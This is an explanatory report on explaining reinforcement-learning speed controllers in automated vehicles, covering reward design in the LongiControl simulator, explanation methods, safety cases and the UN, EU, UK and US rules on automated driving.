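# Explaining deep reinforcement-learning speed controllers in autonomous vehicles: what safety assurance needs

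## What is a learned speed controller, and what would it mean to explain one?

A speed controller is the part of a vehicle's software that sets how hard the vehicle accelerates or brakes. Conventional controllers follow rules that engineers write and tune by hand, so an engineer can look up the rule that made the car slow down. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* that hand-tuning takes a long time and that the rules carry over poorly to situations nobody foresaw. Researchers have therefore used deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) to train neural networks to control speed by trial and error. But nobody can read from the trained network why it brakes at one moment and not at another. Little research has been done on explaining these speed controllers, and most of it comes from simulation.

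### The task, and who is driving

Longitudinal control manages a car's speed and acceleration along its lane through the accelerator and brake, while lateral control steers the car. Kuutti and colleagues note that lateral controllers usually work from camera images, whereas longitudinal controllers rely on measured distances and relative speeds, often from radar or lidar (laser ranging). This makes speed control a comparatively easy place to attempt an explanation, because the inputs are a few named physical quantities rather than thousands of pixels.

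The usual inputs are the car's own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the closing speed (how fast that gap is shrinking) and the speed limit. The output is one command, either an acceleration or a pedal position. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a car-following controller by Cui and colleagues that receives the gap and both cars' velocities and picks one of three commands: slower, idle or faster. *LongiControl* (Dohmen, Liessner and colleagues, 2021) presents a simulated single-lane road on which the controller receives seven numbers: its speed, its previous acceleration, the current limit, the next two limits within 150 m and the distances to them. Ten times a second it returns a number between -1 (the hardest braking available) and 1 (the strongest acceleration). The gap is not an input, because the simulation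 treats a car ahead as another speed limit. A controller that receives current and upcoming limits is called speed-limit-aware.

Cars already on the road have functions that look similar from the driver's seat. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and slows to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) describes its goal as partial automation that relieves the driver. ISO intends ACC for highways and does not require it to react to stationary or slow-moving objects, so the driver has to. In *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering body SAE International says that a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver and is neglecting it.

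Intelligent speed assistance deals with the speed limit, not the gap to the vehicle ahead. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the system to display the limit and either warn a speeding driver or hold the speed down. The display shows what the regulation calls the perceived speed limit, which the system obtains from signs, roadside signals or map data and which can differ from the legal limit. A learned controller that takes a limit as an input can likewise receive the wrong one. According to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*, the driver remains in control throughout and can switch the assistance off or override it by pressing the accelerator a little harder.

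In fully automated driving, Levels 3 to 5 on SAE's scale of 0 to 5, the system performs the complete driving task, including crash avoidance. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the PAVE education campaign, gives SAE's plain wording that the person in the driver's seat is not driving when such a feature is on. A learned policy could in principle be part of either ACC or a fully automated system, but the stakes of not understanding it differ. A supervising driver may catch a bad command from ACC, whereas full automation requires evidence, before the car leaves the factory, that bad commands are rare enough or harmless.

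### One braking decision

A car is travelling at the 100 km/h speed limit, with a 60 km/h sign 100 m ahead. Its controller has to output a command for the next tenth of a second.

In reinforcement learning, the numbers the controller receives are called the state, and the command it gives is called the action. The policy is the function from states to actions. After each action, the simulation returns a reward, a single number that scores the step. The training algorithm tries commands and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, without being given the correct commands.

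The formula for the score is the reward function, and engineers have to write it. Dohmen and colleagues subtract four penalties at every step:

reward = −|v − v_lim| / v_lim − 0.5 × energy − jerk − speeding

Here v is the car's speed, v_lim is the speed limit, jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, and speeding is 1 when the car exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise.

Judged on the next step alone, braking looks like a mistake. At 100 km/h in a 100 zone the speed terms cost nothing, and at 90 km/h they cost 0.1. The reason to brake lies beyond the sign, where a car still doing 100 pays 0.67 for its deviation from the limit and a further 1 for speeding, at every step. For this reason the algorithm does not maximise the immediate reward. It maximises the expected discounted return, a sum over all the steps to come:

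return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (2021), trained a controller on the LongiControl road with γ = 0.995. At ten steps a second, a penalty about 14 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one. The sign in the example is 3.6 seconds away, so a penalty there keeps most of its weight.

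In this example, leaving out energy and jerk, a car that brakes evenly from now on and reaches 60 km/h at the sign accumulates a discounted penalty of about 8. A car that holds 100 km/h up to the sign and then brakes equally hard accumulates about 46. Early braking therefore has a much lower total penalty, even though its penalty on the first step is higher.

Liessner and colleagues use an actor-critic design to build this comparison into the policy during training. One network, the actor, turns the state into a command. A second network, the critic, takes the state and a command and estimates the return that will follow. After each step, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next state. It then adjusts the actor to produce commands with higher estimates. Repeated over many simulated drives, these updates make the actor brake before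 the sign, and after training it can drive without the critic.

So the comparison between 8 and 46, which is the reason to brake in any ordinary sense, is not written anywhere in the actor, the network that drives the car. The actor of Liessner and colleagues does arithmetic on seven inputs, using two layers of 256 units and about 68,000 adjustable numbers, or weights, which is small by current standards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance* (2024) describes another simulated longitudinal controller with three such layers and over 131,000 weights between those layers alone.

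A hand-written cruise rule might add one constant times the error in the gap to another constant times the closing speed, and an engineer can see at once what happens if either constant doubles. Anyone with the actor's file can inspect every weight, but no weight stands for "slow down before a lower limit". Each unit in the first layer mixes all seven inputs, each unit in the second mixes all 256 results, and every unit outputs zero when its sum is negative. As the car moves, different units drop to zero, which changes the formula linking inputs to command. An engineer could write out the formula that applied at the moment of braking, but it might no longer apply a few metres further on.

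### Four things that "why did it brake?" can mean

Someone who asks why the car braked may want to know which inputs led to the command. An answer might be "mostly the lower speed limit ahead, and slightly the current speed". Feature attribution methods produce such answers by assigning each input a share of the contribution to the command. SHAP is the one researchers have tried on speed controllers.

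The questioner may instead want to know which objective the braking served. Slowing down before the sign avoids the speeding penalty and may also save energy, and a list of influential inputs does not distinguish between these purposes. The actor-critic design described above does not distinguish between them either, because the reward function adds the penalties into one number before learning begins. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) makes a related distinction between explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and predictions of those outcomes. In its example, a car finds its way by road signs that show direction and distance at each junction. The sign at the first junction may influence how the car acts there but not the total distance it travels, so an input that influences a command does not necessarily influence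 the outcome.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the command, such as "Had the next limit been 80, the car would have coasted." It can differ from an attribution. Suppose a slow lorry and a lower speed limit are both ahead, and either would have been enough to make the car brake. An attribution divides the credit between them, while a counterfactual explanation shows that the car would still have braked without the lorry. An investigator would probably want to know this if the lorry's driver were accused. Saulières (2026) notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that counterfactual explanations are under-represented in work on reinforcement learning, citing an earlier survey by Gajcin and Dusparic.

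Finally, "why" can be a question about training, as simulation experiments by Dohmen and colleagues show. When they removed every penalty except the one for deviating from the speed limit, the resulting controller broke speed limits, because the formula penalized driving 5 km/h too fast exactly as much as driving 5 km/h too slow. Studying the controller's inputs at the moment of speeding would not have shown this as directly. The length of training also matters. In their example run, an early version completed the course but ignored the limits, a later one respected them but drove rather slowly, and only after still longer training did the car drive smoothly and close to the limit.

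Whichever of these the questioner means, the explanation can be local, accounting for a single action in a single state, or global, describing how the policy behaves in general. Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers, also distinguishes explanations of a sequence of actions, such as one complete approach to a junction. These scopes are easy to confuse in practice. "It braked here because of the 60 sign" is a local explanation, so it does not imply that the car brakes for every 60 sign, or for this one in heavier traffic.

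Post-hoc methods explain a network after it has been trained. The alternative is to use a controller that people can read, such as a decision tree, a set of rules or an equation. Engineers can train a readable policy directly or train one to imitate a neural network, which is called policy distillation. Liessner and colleagues chose a post-hoc method because they think the readable alternatives give up the progress that neural networks have brought to reinforcement learning. However, a post-hoc explanation may not match what the network computes. Researchers call the degree of match fidelity. It is also a concern for a distilled copy if the original network still controls the car, but not when the readable policy itself is in control.

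### Understanding a controller and showing that it is safe

Safety assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system's risks are acceptable in a stated use. For an automated vehicle, that use is its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic it is designed for. The safety case is the document that combines this evidence. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposed United Nations regulation on automated driving would require a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, along with virtual, track and real-world testing.

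A claim in such a case might be that, within the ODD, the car always keeps enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead. Because of the word "always", the claim covers every state the car can meet there, whereas a local explanation covers only one. Dividing each of LongiControl's seven inputs into only ten bands gives ten million combinations, though not all of them are possible on a real road. A minute of driving passes through at most 600.

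Understanding a controller is also neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Dohmen and colleagues' controller with the single penalty sped even though they understood why. Conversely, a simple separate component could cap every command at a level that leaves the car room to stop. If the sensors and brakes work and the assumptions about other traffic are correct, that cap limits what the car does, whether or not anyone knows why the network's command exceeded it.

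Liessner and colleagues write that a controller is unsuitable for safety-relevant use if nobody can understand how it reaches its decisions. This seems a fair prediction of what engineers will accept, but it is incomplete as a criterion of safety, because their own method sets no bound on speed or distance. The method does offer a way to catch certain faults. They argue that if the attributions showed a very high speed pushing the controller to accelerate further, that would be a strong sign of misbehaviour. An engineer who saw this would know where to test next, but finding no such sign along one simulated route would reveal little about states the route never reached.

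## Who asks for the reasons, and what does the law require?

In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency responsible for vehicle defects, opened an inquiry into about 416,000 Tesla cars. Over nine months it had received 354 complaints about cars that slowed abruptly at highway speed, for no apparent reason, while the driver-assistance system was controlling the speed. Drivers call this phantom braking. By May 2022 the number of complaints had reached 758, and NHTSA asked Tesla for its records. The inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage toward a possible recall, and seems to have still been open in 2025.

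The case shows who wants the reasons for a speed command and why. It is not evidence about the controllers described in the previous section, because the complaints do not establish that a network trained by reinforcement learning caused the braking.

A developer wants to know what to repair. The input may have been wrong, for example because the camera software mistook a shadow for a slow car or the map supplied the 60 km/h limit of a parallel road. The developer then needs to look at the sensors or the map. If the input was right and the policy responded badly to it, the developer needs to look at the reward function or the training runs. The explanation "it braked because of the car ahead" does not separate these cases on its own, because the policy would react to a falsely detected car exactly as it would to a real one.

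A type-approval authority must approve a vehicle before anyone may sell it. Its assessor has the manufacturer's claims and a limited number of tests, and needs to know whether good behaviour in those tests will carry over to other roads. The assessor usually has no braking incident to explain, but a reason for the controller's behaviour is useful if it helps them choose which scenario to test next.

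Defect investigators examine cars after they have been sold. NHTSA could establish from complaints alone that the braking was frequent, and from crash reports whether it was harmful. But it also had to answer questions about the mechanism: whether 758 complaints had one cause or several, which cars were affected, and whether a software update would remove the fault or only make it rarer.

### Which rules cover which function

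The UN adopted its first worldwide rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, but they would not have applied to the Teslas. The rules exclude assisted systems, in which a human is still driving, AFP reported in The Korea Herald. Other rules cover most of the speed functions in ordinary cars.

| Function | Who is driving | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control without steering support | The driver | General rules on brakes and vehicle safety |
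| Adaptive cruise control combined with steering support | The driver | UN Regulation 171 |
| Intelligent speed assistance | The driver | EU Delegated Regulation 2021/1958 |
| Automated lane keeping | The system, until the driver takes over | UN Regulation 157 |
| The complete driving task within a stated domain | The system | UN Regulation 185 or Global Technical Regulation 26; in the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 for fully automated vehicles |

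The introduction to Regulation 171, as published on EUR-Lex, makes drivers responsible for control at all times and requires them to monitor the road constantly. Robotics and Automation News (2025) lists adaptive cruise control among the functions the regulation covers. However, the regulation concerns systems that help with steering and speed together, so cruise control on its own seems to fall outside it. The law would therefore be least specific for a learned cruise controller of the kind researchers have tried to explain.

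Lawyers sometimes misclassify Regulation 157. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) refers to it as a driver-assistance regulation, while a presentation by the Government of Flanders (2024) classes it as automated driving. The second classification fits better, since the system drives while it is active. The regulation's text, as reproduced by Lexploria, forbids the active system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The original version also set minimum following distances, such as 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle ahead at 60 km/h. An inspector can check a requirement like that with a stopwatch, without an explanation of the controller.

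### Two UN instruments and one disputed date

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, voted twice on rules with the same substance because its members belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea. A vehicle approved in one of them can be sold in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China. The 1998 agreement does not provide mutual recognition, and Inside Global Tech describes its regulations as non-binding templates that each country can choose to adopt. According to AFP, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part in the vote and approved the rules unanimously, and 13 countries voted for the global regulation.

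Regulation 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object, according to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026). The notice went out to the parties on 30 July 2026 and gives them six months to object. If too few do, the regulation is adopted and enters into force on the day that period ends. Other reports of the date vary. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave roughly one month after the vote. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the association of European automotive suppliers, gave late 2026 or early 2027, and an official of the UN working party told AFP that he expected January 2027.

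NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a favourable vote establishes the global regulation at once, with no such waiting period. Each country then begins its own procedure and must notify the forum if it cannot adopt the text.

Both instruments put most of the work on the manufacturer. It must run a safety management system, meaning audited procedures for finding and reducing risks from development until the vehicles leave service. It must also write the safety case and support it with tests. Gardner (2026) stresses in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single method of testing is enough. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. Throughout, the system is required to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

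Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the texts rely more on these three elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

### What the UN rules require of a speed command

A manufacturer has to state the speed limits of the roads its system is designed for, and the system must obey traffic law, including those limits. The rules describe the other required results for speed and distance in general terms. Sidley quotes the January draft of the global regulation, under which the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and notes that the draft contains no objective, quantitative performance requirements. A minimum gap in seconds, like the one in Regulation 157, would be such a requirement. The manufacturer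 has to propose a suitable following distance and defend it in the safety case.

The draft regulation also has a clause against unreasonable disruption to traffic. A vehicle that brakes for no reason can endanger the traffic behind it, even if it obeys every speed limit and hits nobody. A British proposal for interpreting the clause, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would treat slowing for traffic lights or joining from a slip road as normal interaction, even though other drivers may have to adjust their speed. Repeated hard braking on an empty motorway fits neither example, so an authority could plausibly treat phantom braking in an automated vehicle as a breach.

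The global regulation gives neural networks no special treatment. Sidley reports that it does not mandate any specific technology, and CLEPA calls the framework strictly technology-neutral. In October 2026, after the vote, the Netherlands suggested an "AI management system" covering training data, model development, testing and changes to the model. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the system would regulate AI through a company's processes and avoid special test procedures for it. There would be little reason to propose this if the adopted rules already contained requirements for learned components.

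The published accounts of the rules describe no duty to explain individual commands. The closest thing is a clarification that SAE International proposed in May 2026 for the clause on collisions. If the system is involved in a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's own tests, the manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause and provide an explanation. If the system helped to cause the collision, the manufacturer would also have to show, before approval, how it has dealt with the causes. The proposal applies only to collisions, so hard braking that doesn't lead to one would not trigger it. The root cause of a collision can also differ from the reason for a command. For example, an investigator would accept a misaligned radar as the root cause without anyone examining how the policy works internally.

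After approval, the monitoring duty applies. SAE proposed that, under this duty, a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is one. Under that wording, a single unexplained braking event would hardly matter, but a pattern like the one in the Tesla complaints might. The manufacturer would then have to explain the pattern well enough to correct it, which for a learned controller may well mean finding out what triggers the braking.

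A carmaker might also have to get the answer from another company. Britain and its approval authority have raised the possibility of approving an automated driving system as a separate unit, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. They say this could avoid repeated assessments, but they list withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. A carmaker that bought in a trained speed controller could face the same difficulties.

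### The duty to record

The global regulation requires a data storage system for automated driving. According to Sidley, the system must store safety-related performance data, protect them from manipulation and make them retrievable in standard formats through an electronic interface, and the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret them. Gardner expects insurers and enforcement authorities to use the records.

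A record of what a vehicle did doesn't necessarily show why. To reconstruct a learned speed command, an investigator would need the numbers the policy received at that moment and the exact version of the network that was running. Anyone with both could rerun the network to check whether it gives the same command, or test how a different gap would have changed it. "Safety-related performance data" need not include the policy's inputs or the network version.

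For a small speed controller, the missing data would take up very little storage. The seven inputs of the *LongiControl* controller, stored ten times a second at four bytes each, take 280 bytes a second, or about one megabyte per hour of driving. A system that works directly from camera images would have far more to store. The least burdensome useful addition to the law may therefore be a duty to keep the policy's inputs and version number, whatever method of explanation is used.

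The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has looked at what the public expects. In what ITU (2021) calls the Molly problem, a driverless car hits a young girl who is crossing the road alone, and nobody sees it. ITU surveyed people on how automated vehicles should behave after a collision, and framed the question in terms of the data they would expect to exist. A later section discusses how far such data help after a crash.

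### Europe tests the whole vehicle

The EU had its own rules for fully automated vehicles four years before the UN vote. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how an authority approves their driving systems. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, it covers a safety management system, parameters for traffic scenarios, criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept and validation results, and the data to be reported from vehicles in use. Germany's approval authority, the KBA, asks for a certificate for the safety management system before it grants approval, according to its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*.

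In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) asks how this regulation can handle systems that nobody can fully inspect. He starts from three kinds of opacity described by the sociologist Jenna Burrell: companies keep their algorithms secret, most people lack the training to read them, and the mathematics of machine learning does not match human ways of reasoning. He adds a fourth, which arises when a system interacts with an open physical environment. This fourth kind matters for speed control because even a one-line cruise rule can produce surprising braking when twenty cars follow one another. A readable controller would therefore remove only part of the uncertainty.

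In Eriksson's analysis, the regulation narrows the conditions in which the vehicle may drive, uses scenarios to test the behaviour of the whole system rather than the workings of particular components, and moves much of the checking to public roads and the period after sale. It does not try to reveal how the system works internally. He concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty and that the public have become subjects in a continuing experiment. That last judgement is harsh, since new medicines and aircraft also stay under observation after approval, but his description of the tests fits the rules the EU has since added.

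*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) introduced detailed requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. Until then, fully automated vehicles could use the EU's scheme only in small series of at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. The amendment prepares for valet parking without that limit. The parking system must always keep a safe distance, which the manufacturer specifies, and adapt its speed "in an anticipatory manner". In one test, the examiner puts a small object in the car's path at each of eight kinds of place, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The car must stop, then drive on once the examiner removes the object.

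This is a good test of whether the car stops, but it does not show whether the car stopped for the object or for something that came with it, such as its shadow on a well-lit floor. A test on a different floor might show which, though only if someone thinks to run it.

The European Transport Safety Council objected that draft EU rules required anticipatory behaviour without explicitly including it in the assessment. This objection applies directly to a speed-limit-aware controller, which is meant to slow the vehicle before it reaches a lower speed limit.

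### Is there a "right to explanation" of a braking decision?

The common claim that EU law gives everyone a right to an explanation of automated decisions has a basis in data-protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. For such decisions, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

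The EU Court of Justice strengthened this entitlement in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit as poor. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that it could be informative to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy has to submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the person asking.

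A braking command is a poor fit for these articles. The policy takes a gap, some speeds and a limit as inputs, and it does not evaluate a person. The car's driving record may well be personal data if it can be linked to the owner. Article 15 then gives the owner access to the record, but that access is not an explanation of why the car braked. A passenger injured by sudden braking could argue that the command affected them significantly, but it would be a considerable stretch to call a deceleration of 6 m/s² a decision about that passenger in the sense that a refusal of credit is a decision about an applicant.

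The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a more explicit right. Article 86 lets a person affected by certain decisions ask for a clear account of the part that a high-risk AI system played in them. It covers systems listed in Annex III, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring. Vehicles come under Section B of Annex I, which lists the type-approval laws. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in products covered by those laws from nearly all of the Act, including Article 86 and the direct duties on logging, technical documentation and transparency. The Commission's 2025 proposal for the Omnibus package of amendments left this division in place.

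The Act still obliges the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components. One such requirement is that a system must be transparent enough for the people who deploy it to interpret its output. If European vehicle law ever requires explanations of speed commands, the duty will probably come from these new rules, as a technical specification for manufacturers. It would not give drivers or pedestrians a personal right to an explanation.

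### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also bases authorisation on results. A vehicle must pass a "self-driving test", which means that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally, and the company responsible for it, the authorised self-driving entity, must ensure that it continues to do so. According to the article on Mondaq, many of the Act's provisions are not yet in force. Some of these bear on reasons more directly than anything in the UN rules. Ministers will be able to demand information and interviews from the company in an investigation, and the company will commit an offence if it gives false or misleading safety information. These powers can make the company disclose any explanation it has, but they do not oblige it to build a controller whose decisions can be explained.

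The government has also drafted a Statement of Safety Principles, which will guide the authorisation of vehicles and the yearly review of their performance. Its ten principles include improving safety for all and interacting safely with the people most at risk. Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers whose firm responded to the consultation, note that the draft does not expressly cover data collection or monitoring. They report that officials think the statement could later be used to judge a vehicle's behaviour in a collision, which would be hard to do without good records.

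In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety rule for automated driving is in force. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not write the UN text into its own regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and testing, and plans to take comments until July 2027. American regulators therefore have no approval stage at which to ask how a speed controller works. They ask when complaints arrive, as they did in 2022, and by then the controller is in several hundred thousand cars.

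### Should the law require explanations?

The case for requiring reasons is that tests can cover only a few situations. Suppose the parking car stops for the object in all eight places. If the assessor could also see that the command depended on the measured distance to the object, they would have some grounds to expect the car to stop in a ninth place. If the command depended on the shadow, the eight passes would be much weaker evidence than they seemed. Counting outcomes on the road can't easily replace this knowledge, because serious events are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that such an event happens less than once in a million kilometres takes about three million kilometres of driving without one, and a new version of the network puts some of that evidence in doubt.

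Those who would regulate only outcomes can reply that a bad explanation is worse than none. Requiring reasons rewards manufacturers for producing convincing ones, and an authority has no simple way to check their fidelity. The requirement might also lead regulators to approve a readable controller over an unreadable one that crashes less. Human drivers already get their licences by showing an examiner that they can drive acceptably. Some outcomes are also common enough to measure. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and time to collision scored 0.832. A regulator can monitor both without knowing anything about the controller's policy.

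At the approval stage, the second position seems stronger, at least until someone shows that explanations of speed controllers are reliable. But the comparison with human drivers no longer holds after a failure, because cars with the same software, unlike human drivers, all have the same policy and may repeat the same mistake. Somebody then has to find the cause to know whether an update has removed it. A duty to preserve the evidence and investigate serious or repeated failures would meet that need, and it would have to cover hard braking even when no collision follows.

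The UN drafting group has begun to discuss end-to-end systems, which are harder to explain because a single AI model does everything from perception to the driving decision. In October 2026 Japan submitted a paper that listed limited insight into these systems' decisions, difficulty in reproducing them and difficulty in finding root causes after accidents. It proposed that the group consider whether such systems need their own requirements. The topic is on the agenda for the group's meeting in The Hague in December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A separate speed controller with a handful of named inputs avoids much of the difficulty in reproducing decisions, since an engineer who has the inputs can repeat the decision at a desk.

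## How are learned cruise and speed-limit controllers built, and how well do they drive?

Dohmen and colleagues designed LongiControl so that an ordinary notebook computer could train a speed controller on it fairly quickly. Other researchers have since used it to test explanation methods, including SHAP, and to compare ways of saving energy. It is useful for seeing how engineers build a speed-limit-aware controller, although it is only a simulation. Research on following a vehicle ahead has gone beyond simulation, with a trial of 100 cars on an American motorway.

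### A road made of speed limits

Each training drive uses a new random route. The simulator randomly picks speed limits between 20 and 100 km/h, in steps of ten, and places them at least 100 m apart. Neighbouring limits never differ by more than 40 km/h, because Dohmen and colleagues expected larger jumps to be hard to learn. One of the controller's seven inputs is the car's previous acceleration, so the network can account for how abrupt its next command would be. The simulator rescales all seven inputs to between 0 and 1, since networks usually train faster when their inputs are of similar size.

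The output works like a pair of pedals, with the accelerator above 0 and the brake below it. At 0 neither pedal is down and the car coasts, losing speed to air and rolling resistance, so holding a steady speed takes a positive command. For positive commands the simulator calculates

acceleration = coasting value + command × (strongest acceleration − coasting value)

and for negative ones it moves from the coasting value towards the strongest braking in the same way. All of these values depend on the car's speed. A command of 0.3 at 30 km/h therefore produces a different acceleration from a command of 0.3 at 90 km/h, and an investigator who has only the commands can't work out how hard the car braked.

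The simulation represents a vehicle ahead only as an extra speed limit that depends on the distance to the vehicle and the difference in speed. Dohmen and colleagues argue that randomly placed limits are equivalent to random traffic. This is only partly convincing, because a sign stays in place and the controller receives its value up to 150 m in advance, while a car in front can brake at any moment. The limits also cannot represent a stationary queue, since the lowest is 20 km/h and a limit of 0 would break the reward formula, which divides by the limit. A controller trained on these routes has never had to stop, so its good results there don't show how it would behave behind a braking lorry.

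### What an assessor can read from the reward

The reward has four penalties, and the penalty for deviating from the speed limit is the one that makes the controller move the car. Dohmen and colleagues explain that if the reward penalized only energy use, the controller would do best by keeping the car still.

An assessor can learn a good deal from this formula before anyone trains a network. A simple example is a 50 km/h limit, with energy and jerk left out.

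| Speed | Penalty for deviation | Penalty for speeding | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 49 km/h | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 51 km/h | 0.02 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 90 km/h | 0.80 | 1 | 1.80 |

The controller has no incentive to stop on an open road when it can drive at 49 km/h, which carries a fiftieth of the penalty for standing still. But an assessor worried about phantom braking would notice that the formula doesn't account for the traffic behind, and that it penalizes a full stop slightly less than driving 1 km/h too fast.

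Most of the penalty for speeding applies once the car is 1 km/h over the limit. A car at 90 km/h has about three times the kinetic energy of a car at 51 km/h, but its penalty is less than twice as large. The formula therefore penalises time spent above the limit much more than how far the car exceeds it. This would matter if the controller received a limit late, when the car was already far above it.

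The score is highest at exactly 50 km/h, right next to the jump in the penalty, and the fully trained controller drives close to that speed. The simulation gives the controller its exact speed and the exact limit. In a real car, a speed reading 1 km/h too low could put such a controller over the limit for the whole drive.

Apart from the small effect of discounting, the jerk penalty does not favour a gentle onset of braking over a sudden one. If a car goes from constant speed to braking at 3 m/s² in one step, the jerk is 30 m/s³. If it takes ten steps, the jerk is 3 m/s³ in each, which also adds up to 30. The formula does penalise a car that brakes, releases the pedal and brakes again.

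One controller sped because its only penalty was the symmetrical one for deviation. If a car brakes evenly from 100 to 60 km/h, and discounting is ignored, the total deviation is smallest when it loses 25 km/h before the sign and 15 km/h after it, so the best-scoring car would enter the 60 zone at 75 km/h. When Dohmen and colleagues restored the penalty for speeding, the controller kept to the limits. When they also added terms for energy and jerk, it used less energy and accelerated more smoothly.

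### When the formula predicts the wrong thing

In these experiments the behaviour changed as expected from the formula. Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026) found an exception in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They took the electric car and reward function from LongiControl, varied the weight on energy (originally 0.5), and trained a controller for each weight with TD3, a widely used actor-critic algorithm. Each controller then drove a simulated 1,000 m track. The last column below is calculated from the times.

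| Weight on energy | Energy (kWh) | Time (s) | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 77.6 | 46.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.202 | 77.2 | 46.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.187 | 85.0 | 42.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.172 | 87.1 | 41.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.165 | 115.3 | 31.2 |
| Model-based optimiser | 0.181 | 75.2 | 47.9 |

Svedlund and colleagues point out that, over the whole range, a higher weight goes with lower energy use and a slower drive. But when the weight went from 0.25 to 0.5, energy use rose from 0.187 to 0.197 kWh and the car drove faster.

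If training always found the best policy, this could not happen. Write E for the energy a policy uses and D for the sum of its other penalties. Policy 1 is the best one at weight 0.25 and policy 2 is the best one at weight 0.5, so

D₁ + 0.25 E₁ ≤ D₂ + 0.25 E₂

D₂ + 0.5 E₂ ≤ D₁ + 0.5 E₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves E₂ ≤ E₁, so the policy with the higher weight should use no more energy than the other. It used more, so at least one of the two was probably not the best policy for its own formula. The test track may also differ from what training optimised, which is a discounted total over the training drives. The controller with weight 0.5 was both faster and more economical than those with weights 0 and 0.1, which also suggests imperfect training.

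There is one figure per weight, with no indication of how much it would change if the training were repeated, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Whatever the size, an assessor can't rely on the reward function to predict what the trained network does. The function records what the engineers asked for and shows some faults in advance, such as the symmetrical penalty, but someone has to measure the network's behaviour separately for every version.

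The optimiser in the last row first fits a simple physical model of the car to driving data. It then divides the known route into short pieces and calculates how long the car should spend on each to use the least energy within a given total time. Every solution has to meet the speed limits, whereas a controller in LongiControl can break a limit and receive a penalty. A conventional feedback controller then keeps the car close to the calculated speeds. At the same travel time as the TD3 controller with weight 0.5, this method used about 8% less energy, and it needed at most a hundredth of the simulated driving steps. An engineer investigating why the car slowed down can also look at the planned speeds and see which limit they had to meet.

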